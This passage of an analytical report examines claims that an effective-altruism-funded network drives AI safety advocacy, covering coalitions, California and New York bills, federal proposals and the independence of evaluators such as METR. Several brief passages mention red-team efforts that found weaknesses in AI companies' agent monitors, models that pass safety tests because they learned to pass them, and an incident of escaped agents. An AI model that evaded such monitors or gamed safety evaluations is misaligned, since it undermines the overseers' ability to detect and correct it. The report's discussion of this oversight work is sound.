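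These disagreements are good evidence that the allies think for themselves, since a donor who wanted followers to repeat a message about extinction would not choose people who call that message a sales pitch. But because the allies disagree with the message, their support provides little evidence that worry about extinction is widespread.

### How much of the breadth the network organised

The accusers reply that the network assembled these allies and then pointed to them as proof of popular support. Safety groups did organise much of the cooperation. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Parents RISE! and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Hardin (2026), the institute's press contact, wrote that the coalition had drafted the declaration in several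 workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. The institute's co-founder, Max Tegmark, personally invited participants.

A safety group, or a group that one had started, had a part in every major statement discussed here:

| Statement | Safety group involved | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on extinction, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Make extinction risk a global priority |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Prohibit superintelligence for now |
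| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Future of Life Institute | Keep humans in charge of AI |
| Trump allies' letter, May 2026 | Humans First | Require government approval of dangerous models |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Encode and Guidelight | Develop tools to pace AI research |

The signatures are therefore weak evidence of a spontaneous movement, since someone had to write to all these people, but they are better evidence that the signatories agreed. Randi Weingarten, head of the American Federation of Teachers, helped draft the March declaration after months of talks with Tegmark. She said the union and the institute had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it", according to AIChief's summary of a report in *The Verge*. The union already had its own guidelines for AI in schools. Large unions also have their own members and money, so they can refuse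 an invitation from a nonprofit.

The cooperation has continued. The Pro-Human AI Coalition lists more than 50 member organisations, and its co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and the businessman Frank McCourt. The coalition openly plans campaigns with messages "proven to move people from concern to action". *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) reported that Coxon was due to appear with Sanders and Bannon at a "pro-human" event on 15 September 2026, a week after he resigned. Such an event takes planning, but Bannon and Sanders had both criticised the industry long before the planning began.

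Payment gives more reason for doubt than an invitation does. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects to make content about AI safety since the previous year and planned to spend $100,000 a month. Some creators who had worked with the movement mostly posted about other subjects. A viewer who sees several such creators warn about AI in the same month may think each became worried independently. Whether this misleads anyone depends on whether the creators disclose the money, and the same test applies to influencers who attack "doomers".

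Industry has also paid for the appearance of broad support. Transformer reported in spring 2026 that some child safety groups joined the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition because they agreed with its stated aims, then left once they realised OpenAI was its hidden sponsor.

### The Humans First case

The accusers' best example of outside concern created by the network is Humans First, which campaigns for limits on AI. Dossier reported that Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal incorporated the group in California while they worked at the Center for AI Safety, and later set up a companion lobbying organisation. It also reported that the group's website did not mention either founder, and that its early Instagram posts showed almost only staff of EA-aligned organisations. It concluded that the whole campaign was astroturf.

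The group's origin in the Center for AI Safety is no longer disputed. The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026) says that the group "was spun out of" the center. When a reporter for Spitfire News asked about funding at a town hall in Manhattan, an organiser said that the center had incubated the group, which had since become independent and applied for charitable status. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation was the center's largest funder in 2023 and 2024, according to Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*.

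The critics have a fair complaint about disclosure. Visitors to a website that described Humans First as a movement of "everyday people" would reasonably have wanted to know that two employees of a well-funded safety organisation had started it. The organiser gave a straight answer about the group's past, but only when a reporter asked, and did not say in that answer who pays for the group now.

The case that the supporters are fake is weaker. Amy Kremer, a former Tea Party leader who chairs the group, told the *Times* that she got involved because of the "monster of social media" and the lack of regulation. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reports that she, Bannon, Steinhauser and other Trump allies asked for mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models in the group's letter of May 2026. Bannon had by then been warning about AI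 and jobs for more than a year. Even Dossier accepted that his and Beck's scepticism might be genuine, and wrote that the coalition's organisers had "harvested" these views rather than built them.

The group does not behave much like a front for Anthropic either. At its town halls, it asked politicians to refuse money from 11 "Big AI" companies, including Anthropic.

The Manhattan meeting drew more than 50 people in March 2026. An organiser raised the possibility that AI could surpass human intelligence and kill everyone, and one man had come because he had read Yudkowsky and Soares's book. But a student feared losing entry-level jobs, a therapist worried about patients who took their problems to flattering chatbots, and almost everyone raised a hand when asked about mass surveillance. The safety community had helped bring them to the meeting, but most of the worries they described were not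 the ones it is known for.

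## What happened to AI bills when their supporters were called a lobby

Since 2024, opponents of several AI safety bills have told the public that effective altruists were behind the bills. One of those bills failed, another became law, and no lawmaker seems to have said publicly that the accusation changed their vote. Committee records list a bill's supporters and opponents and summarise their arguments, so they help show whether an accusation made online also reached lawmakers.

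### SB 1047 in California

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to *SB 1047* (2024), a June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill covered models that cost over $100 million to train and used about ten times as much computing power as any existing model. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, and assess it before release. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. From 2028 they would also have needed a certificate from an outside auditor.

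In California, a bill's "sponsors" are outside groups that help write and promote it. SB 1047's three sponsors were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice (now Encode), and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that wanted the state to build a public computing cluster.

The charge was prominent that summer. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, answered a list of the bill's EA-affiliated supporters with "EA just doing EA things". The newsletter *From the New World*, which is linked to the anti-regulation group Alliance for the Future, said that "Doomer billionaires" were paying the salaries of a co-sponsor.

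Dean Ball made the most detailed case in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, about a month before the governor's decision. He wrote that the Center for AI Safety had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy and had drafted the bill "in all but name". He also wrote that Open Philanthropy had given money to a housing group that sponsored one of Wiener's earlier bills. That grant is weak evidence about AI, since many people who want more housing have no opinion on whether AI could cause human extinction.

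The community did influence the bill. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, by a blogger who supported the bill, says that the blogger's former girlfriend explained AI risk to Wiener in person some months before he acted. But the sponsors' role was public, and the official analysis names them on its second page.

Ball also described a real conflict of interest. Dan Hendrycks, who leads the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a start-up, Gray Swan, that might have sold services to companies complying with the law. According to Pirate Wires' *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047 AI Bill*, Hendrycks said, a week after the publication reported on his stake, that he would give it up. Astral Codex Ten puts the value of the shares at about $20 million. His decision to divest is the clearest effect the accusations had during the fight over SB 1047, and it removed a reason to distrust the bill.

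Opponents made different arguments to the legislature. The California Chamber of Commerce told the committee that the requirements were vague and would expose developers to liability for other people's misuse of their models. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, said the bill would entrench the largest developers. Its members included Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). By the group's own argument, then, the bill would have helped some of its members. Effective altruism does not appear in the committee's summary of either group's argument.

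Democrats in Congress objected too. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote that the bill was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected misinformation and discrimination. That resembles the left's complaint about the community's priorities, but Lofgren did not suggest a hidden motive and told Wiener she was confident of his "good intentions".

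Wiener weakened the bill in August, dropping a proposed state regulator and the penalty for perjury. Bustamante gives the final votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by size rather than by how people used them. He wrote that smaller models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He called the bill "well-intentioned", agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and did not mention effective altruists or any lobby.

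There is some reason to doubt that Newsom's stated reasons for the veto were his real ones. A year later he signed a bill that also covered only very large models. Before the veto, he had told an audience that, with bills like this, "it depends on who the last person on the call was". The public has no way of knowing whether any of those callers talked about effective altruism.

But other pressures on Newsom are much better documented. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* reports that Andreessen Horowitz hired a Newsom confidant as a lobbyist. The investor Ron Conway, a major Newsom donor, also opposed the bill. Even Astral Codex Ten, which rejects Newsom's explanation, blames donors and their political favours rather than the attacks on effective altruism.

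The companies' opposition also counts against the theory that large developers wanted SB 1047 to shut out rivals. Anthropic first said such regulation was premature, then became more favorable after Wiener accepted some of its suggestions. Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company, supported the bill.

### SB 53 a year later

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) calls Wiener's next bill "much narrower than its predecessor". The bill requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns, but it sets no safety standard they must meet.

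| Provision | SB 1047, June 2024 version | SB 53, September 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Those training models that cost over $100 million | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a very large model |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No |
| Outside audits | Required from 2028 | Not required |
| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of the model's cost, so $10 million for a $100 million model | $1 million |
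| AI companies in support | No frontier company listed | Anthropic |

After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group of experts to advise him. Wiener based SB 53 on the group's report, then negotiated the details with the governor's staff.

The charge played little part in the debate. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a transcript of the bill's last committee hearing, on 11 September, shows that nobody asked who funded the sponsors. Diane Dixon, the vice-chair, asked whether the bill would stifle innovation and whether criminals would obey it, and Joe Patterson asked how it would apply to companies outside California. The trade groups thanked Wiener for his changes and referred members to their letter, which criticised the fines, the reporting deadlines and the focus on large companies. The committee approved the bill by 12 votes to 1,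 and Newsom signed it later that month.

OpenAI had demanded Encode's communications about SB 53 while the bill was pending, so the bill's supporters already faced some suspicion. The White House attacks came in October, after the bill had become law, and so could not have affected its passage. David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, and Nolan reports that another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California.

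Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53, which gives Sacks's accusation some basis. In its letter to the committee, the company said the bill would formalise practices that it and other frontier developers already followed. The bill would therefore require little change from Anthropic and could stop a large competitor from doing less. But the bill exempts start-ups from most of its requirements.

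### The ban on state AI laws and the RAISE Act

In 2025 the accusers' allies tried to pass a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The House approved it as part of President Trump's budget bill, though some members did not know the bill contained it. Woolf recounts how the ban failed in the Senate. Seventeen Republican governors objected that it took away their power to protect citizens. Republican senators Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson also opposed it. Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed on a five-year version with some exemptions, but the deal collapsed after Steve Bannon and others protested to Blackburn's office.

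The Senate then removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, since by the time of the vote everyone could see that the ban had lost, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Most opponents talked about children and states' rights. Safety groups also opposed the ban, but they are very unlikely to have supplied those arguments to 17 governors.

Some critics accused the AI industry of being the lobby. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) quotes Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, saying that "the AI industry controls this White House". A senator who voted for that reason would be judging a policy by its backers, as Tan did.

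New York's RAISE Act provides a better test, because critics were making the charge loudly before the final decision. The bill, which Alex Bores co-wrote, required large developers to have safety plans and disclose serious incidents. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, far higher than those in SB 53.

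That November, while the bill awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's signature, Leading the Future's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, told Weigel that Bores was a tool of the effective altruism movement. Bores replied, "It sounds like they're searching for a boogeyman." A few days later, the group's nonprofit arm began running ads aimed at policymakers. The ads called for AI standards that would protect children and jobs while letting American companies win, and did not repeat the accusation.

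Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53 and reduced the fines. The industry won these concessions, but SB 53 and heavy lobbying are simpler explanations for them than Vlasto's remark.

### The federal bills of 2026

The fight over state laws continued in Congress. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined safety rules for large developers with a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry, civil society and labour groups all objected to parts of it.

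Safety advocates were among the critics. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft's safety rules the best yet proposed at federal level but judged the draft as a whole harmful because of the ban. According to ArcaMax, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but also rejected the ban. A lobby that wanted federal power over AI above all else would probably have accepted the ban to get the safety rules.

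On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. It would have required independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. The bill appeared two days after news of OpenAI's escaped agents, but *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that its core came from the draft published seven weeks earlier. So neither the incident nor a plan to exploit it can have inspired those provisions.

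Not every Republican retreated when the White House attacked effective altruism in September. On 15 September, the day after Trump's first "hoax" posts, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress, partly because Trump still opposed regulation. A president can stop a bill by threatening a veto even if nobody believes what he says about its supporters. Congress was also slow before his posts. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

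*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals that existed by early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Main requirement | Who would test the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan (Democrat) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
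| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Government approval before release | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government safety standards, with possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside the companies |

None of the three bills had become law. The SAFE AI draft and the MONITOR Act were only days old, and Hashim and colleagues quote no opponents of any of the three, so it is too early to tell whether critics will cite effective altruism, METR or Anthropic. METR's funding will probably come up, because two of the bills would give independent testers an official role. It would be a fair subject, since lawmakers would have to decide which donors and clients a tester may have.

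By December, administration officials who had mocked the safety movement in September were requiring one of its main proposals, outside safety audits. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. They also describe the MONITOR Act's approval system as close to what the administration already does.

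### Comparing the cases

| Measure | Was the charge loud before the decision? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Yes | Newsom vetoed it |
| SB 53 | Barely | Newsom signed it |
| Ban on state AI laws | No, and some opponents accused the industry instead | The Senate removed it |
| RAISE Act | Yes, but only after the legislature had voted | Hochul signed a weaker version |
| Original FRONTIER Act | Yes, from September | No floor vote, and Trahan replaced it |

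SB 1047 and the RAISE Act are the only bills that drew the charge prominently and reached a final decision, and only one of them became law. Suppose a bill like these normally has a 60% chance of becoming law and the charge cuts that to 40%, a large effect. The chance that exactly one of two bills becomes law is 48% if the charge has this effect (2 × 0.4 × 0.6) and also 48% if it has none (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). These two cases therefore provide no evidence about whether the charge works. Detecting an effect that large with reasonable confidence would take about 200 similar bills, half with the charge and half without.

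Even a sample of 200 bills could be misleading, because opponents attack hardest when a bill is strict and likely to pass, as SB 1047 was after the State Senate approved it by 32 votes to 1. Strict bills also attract more lobbyists, more calls from donors and more doubts from governors, so they would fail more often than mild ones even if opponents never mentioned effective altruism.

SB 1047 and SB 53 are the most comparable bills, since they had the same author, the same governor and two of the same sponsors. The charge was less prominent the second time, but the bill was also much weaker and followed the recommendations of the governor's own experts. Breadth of support does not explain the different outcomes well. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* reproduces a list of the first bill's final supporters that includes several large unions, a parents' group and more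 than 180 artists.

Lawmakers explain their decisions by citing evidence of danger rather than the character of the people warning about it. In 2024 Representative Ted Lieu told *Politico* that before legislating on advanced AI he would need to know "what is the threat or the harm". When he introduced a bill in July 2026, he cited the escape of OpenAI's agents. Obernolte opposed SB 1047, according to From the New World's *Need to Know*, and two years later wrote a federal bill that required independent audits. He preferred national rules to state ones throughout, so he may have changed his mind less than it appears.

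### Witnesses, arguments and parties

An accusation could change who speaks for a bill without changing any votes. The Center for AI Safety, the main target in 2024, did not sponsor SB 53 and was not on its list of more than 50 supporters. A newer group, the Secure AI Project, took its place as a sponsor. The committee allowed each side two main witnesses, and Wiener brought one from Encode and one from Economic Security California Action, who spoke about young people and public computing. He may have wanted to avoid another argument about effective altruism, or just chosen speakers who would appeal to legislators. Groups from the movement still supported the bill openly, including the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research and the Existential Risk Observatory.

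Critics would say that legislators heard too much from such groups. Ball contrasts Sacramento with Washington, where the Senate invited more than 150 people to forums on AI in 2023, including investors, unions and sceptical scientists. He credits that mix with producing a calmer report. Legislators can reasonably respond to worries about a network by inviting a wider range of witnesses, even if nobody has proved a plot.

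Supporters also said less about extinction. The 2024 analysis of SB 1047 opened with a warning from AI company employees about "human extinction". Nathan Calvin, then a lawyer for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, was already telling KQED that people could back the bill without believing that AI would wake up and kill everyone. At the 2025 hearing, no supporter mentioned extinction. When Dixon asked what could "destroy the human race", Wiener talked about weapons, the banking system and the electric grid. Fear of ridicule might explain the change, but so might Lofgren's criticism that the evidence was thin, or polls showing that voters worry more about misuse. The subject returned once there were incidents to cite, and the SAFE AI draft would let the government limit AI systems' role in building their successors.

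The clearest warning sign that AI safety may be becoming a partisan issue is the drop in Republicans leading the bills. Three of the six lawmakers behind the original FRONTIER Act were Republicans, but Maloy is the only Republican among the five leading the December proposals. Trump's attacks may have made it politically riskier for Republicans to back a safety bill. But the new proposals also leave state laws in place, which Obernolte's version would not have done, and Democrats needed Republican partners less after winning the House in November. Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte. If he and other Republicans decline to support a version with the national standard they want, that would be better evidence that the accusation has made AI safety a partisan issue.

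## Whom the public trusts, and how safety groups have tried to show independence

Two of the three federal proposals of December 2026 would have independent organisations test AI models, so American AI policy may soon depend partly on whether people believe the testers. Most people distrust AI company executives, which makes any tie to Anthropic or OpenAI a liability for a safety group. Some groups have responded with rules about money and conflicts of interest. Others have looked for allies outside the movement, and a few have formed closer ties with AI developers to get better evidence about what the companies are doing.

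### Trust in AI executives

In August 2026 CNBC asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 which of nine technology executives they trusted "to act responsibly on AI". None won the trust of a majority (Wilkins, 2026, *Young People Hate AI CEOs*). Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35%. Alex Karp of the data company Palantir was the most distrusted, with 81% choosing "don't trust". Distrust was 71% for Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, 70% for Elon Musk and 69% for Sam Altman.

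Musk had supported California's SB 1047, while Meta and OpenAI had opposed it, but young adults distrusted Musk and the heads of the two companies about equally. Supporting a safety bill does not seem to have earned Musk much trust, though people have many other reasons to like or dislike him.

Distrust is also common among older people and in other countries. Most American voters do not trust AI company leaders to make decisions in society's interest, according to Johnson (2026) in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*. In Britain, three in five people are "not fans" of AI companies, according to Hale (2026) in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. But Britons dislike tobacco and gambling firms far more, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*

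The wording of these questions matters. In November 2026, YouGov asked Americans a broader question about major AI companies, *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026). Someone could consider an executive honest in general and still expect competition to push the company into recklessness. Jacob Coxon expressed roughly this view when he left Anthropic.

None of these questions mentions METR, the Center for AI Safety or effective altruism (EA), so the answers are a poor guide to how people see them. A person who distrusts Altman might trust a nonprofit more because it criticises him, or might distrust anyone who works with his company.

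Many people probably have no opinion of the safety community. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded a training programme for AI safety content creators, says in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that most of the public responds to the community with "Who are you guys?" This is one organiser's impression, but it fits the surveys by Navigator and Rethink Priorities, in which most Americans did not know who Dario Amodei was and many had no view of the name "effective altruism".

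### Explaining the movement

Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, has treated the attacks of September 2026 as a chance to introduce the movement. He told AFP that its ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes" and that the movement could explain them better, according to eNCA. He also said that the movement was growing again after FTX's collapse damaged it, and cited attendance at an October conference in New York.

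Explaining EA better could help with ridicule, such as the *New York Post*'s description of it as a "wacky cult". It does little to answer complaints about donors, because someone can understand longtermism and still object to a billionaire paying for policy staff. The movement has no official spokesperson. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thinks that is a good thing even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

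Robinson also said that global health has received much more money than AI for many years. That is a fair reply to people who equate EA with AI safety, but it may soon be out of date because Coefficient Giving is quickly increasing its AI safety grants.

### Rules about money

Safety groups that publish a list of donors can answer the accusation that they are a hidden lobby, but not the accusation that the lobby has too much influence. Publishing can even help the accusers, who built much of their case from grants that Coefficient itself had published. Groups still have a reason to publish first, because experiments suggest that people may forgive a conflict of interest more readily when they hear of it from the person who has it.

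METR publishes its supporters' names, bans gifts from AI companies and their staff, and promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it could not remove. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, enough to cover its 2025 operating budget for more than eight years. The money will run out sooner because METR plans to spend it on larger projects, but METR could clearly survive the loss of any one company's goodwill.

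These rules are a good answer to the claim that companies pay for frightening reports, but a weaker one to the claim that billionaires are buying influence for an ideology, since a group that refuses company money has to get it from someone else. METR's list names donors without giving amounts, so readers cannot tell how much comes from people who were already worried about AI or who own shares in Anthropic. Publishing the amounts would settle that without harming METR's research.

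Apollo Research, another evaluator, made nearly the opposite choice. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that it generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price. It adds four safeguards:

- The payment cannot depend on the result.
- Apollo takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
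- Staff with a financial interest in a company do not work on its evaluation.
- Apollo refuses work that would misrepresent its findings.

Financial auditors work on similar terms. Income from customers who pay the market price makes Apollo less dependent on donors with strong opinions about extinction. But a company can hire a different evaluator after a harsh report, so an evaluator that wants another contract may have a reason to be lenient, even if its pay doesn't depend on the results.

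No source of money would satisfy every accuser. Someone who thinks companies use fear to shut out rivals will distrust Apollo's fees, and someone who fears billionaires will distrust METR's donations. An American who believes that foreigners are using AI safety to weaken the country could object even to public money, such as the small part of its income that METR earns by advising the European AI Office. If an organisation has several kinds of funder, at least no single one can close it down.

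### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September essay, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with nearly the same access as employees. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started. It also named the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said that talks with Hugging Face had begun. Accenture has no obvious ties to the EA network, so hiring it partly answers the complaint that friends are evaluating each other's work. But a consulting firm may want to sell Anthropic other services.

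Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to them as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require cuts in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it considers a cut justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed.

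In November OpenAI announced its own scheme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of AI models). The two schemes compare as follows:

| Term | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | A scope agreed with each assessor |
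| Payment | None to METR, which uses free model access | METR takes no company money; Apollo's general policy is to charge the market rate |
| Who publishes | METR | Each assessor |
| What the company can remove | Set categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model designs | Confidential information |
| Delay | No veto over publication | OpenAI can ask for one |

METR tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it asked people not to describe those tests as audits. By the time of its first Frontier Risk Report in 2026, METR had tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could keep any of their unpublished evidence out of the report's public version, but they had no control over METR's conclusions.

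Even the new rights leave a lot to the company's discretion. From August to October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, although a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 would not have surprised them.

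Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that "could accelerate other AI developers". For this assessment, Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public, a much broader right than the one it had announced three weeks earlier, which covered only set categories. METR had started work in August, so an older agreement may have applied. The next such report should make clear whether the narrower terms are in force.

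METR was about as open about the cuts as it could be. It said there had been cuts and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also published a result that weakened its own headline. On a combined index of benchmarks, Anthropic's progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, but 1.4 times as fast when METR included other developers' models.

Still, cuts on this scale make METR's independence more important. Readers who see only the conclusion can't judge the data for themselves and have to trust METR, so any doubts they have about its friends and donors matter more.

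In September, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, made a related criticism in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because there are no settled methods for testing whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A model may do well on a safety test because it learned in training to pass such tests. An accountant can compare a company's books with agreed standards, but an AI evaluator must rely much more on judgement. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself made public, so that more people can help develop the standards.

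### What closeness to the companies has revealed

The best argument for working closely with companies is that it has produced facts outsiders could not have found. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same document. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that the company considered a higher figure "plausible". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

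Nobody outside Anthropic could have made that correction without access. The correction also counts against Kevin Bass's accusation that METR is on Anthropic's payroll, since METR publicly faulted the company's wording in the same month that Anthropic sold shares to the public.

Bass's argument that alarming reports raise the share price might explain that correction, but it does not fit METR's other findings. Those findings show that companies have trouble monitoring their own AI agents, which gives investors no reason to be impressed. In March 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI and found more.

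Expertise helps as much as access does. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Much of that expertise is held by a small circle of people who have worked at AI companies or alongside people who do. Someone without such ties might be easier to trust but might miss things that a former insider would notice quickly.

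### The critics of closeness

Some people in and around the field think the tradeoff is not worth it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges answers "No," citing METR's ties, its size and its lack of power.

Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. This complaint is fair, and a ban on company payments doesn't address it, because evaluators who take no money from a company may still hesitate to embarrass friends who work there.

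But the accountant's standard, if applied strictly, would disqualify a large part of such a small field. A more practical rule would bar evaluators from assessing companies where a partner, housemate or recent colleague works, and require them to disclose weaker ties to readers. METR could also bring in people from other fields to challenge its conclusions before it publishes them.

On size, six researchers can investigate chosen questions, but they cannot watch everything that a company of Anthropic's scale does.

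Gyges's point about power is the hardest to answer. Amodei compared the embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place in banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. An evaluator that wants to keep its access has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody ever mentions it. The White House now requires outside audits, so companies can no longer refuse them altogether, but a company could still replace an auditor it dislikes unless the government chooses the auditor.

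People in AI safety made similar criticisms before the White House's attacks. In a survey from about 2024, described by Transformer, 17 prominent AI safety experts named the field's biggest mistakes, and being "too insular" was one of the two most common answers. Daniel Filan, a METR researcher, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, an observer might suspect something had gone wrong. Richard Ngo, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, said outsiders would find it "difficult to know how much to trust stated motivations", particularly when those motivations led to the same results as deliberately seeking power. These remarks resemble the accusers' charges, but Filan and Ngo were describing how good intentions can go wrong.

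Williams objects to the movement's beliefs as well as its ties. He thinks EA has become "too open to handing the future to AI" and that humanists should take over the lead on safety. Dan Hendrycks, the head of the Center for AI Safety, makes a related argument in *Suicidal Compassion* that some people at AI companies imagine a universe full of happy AIs and might risk human extinction to create it.

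The two essays conflict with the idea of a single network with a single message. Hendrycks attacks ideas that are common in a movement whose main donors have also funded his center. But new leaders would not automatically be more independent, because humanists also need salaries and few donors outside the existing circle fund work on catastrophic risk.

### Whether to build a mass movement

Transformer's article, from the spring of 2026, argues that the community should share control with people who worry about jobs, children, surveillance and data centres. For years its members preferred private meetings with officials and executives, partly because they feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. The article blames this habit for much of the public's distrust. (Coefficient, which funds Transformer, is thus paying for criticism of the network it helped build.)

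Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing alliances for Humans First, said that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together". The existing movement was small. A march on Anthropic's office in March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, most of them white men.

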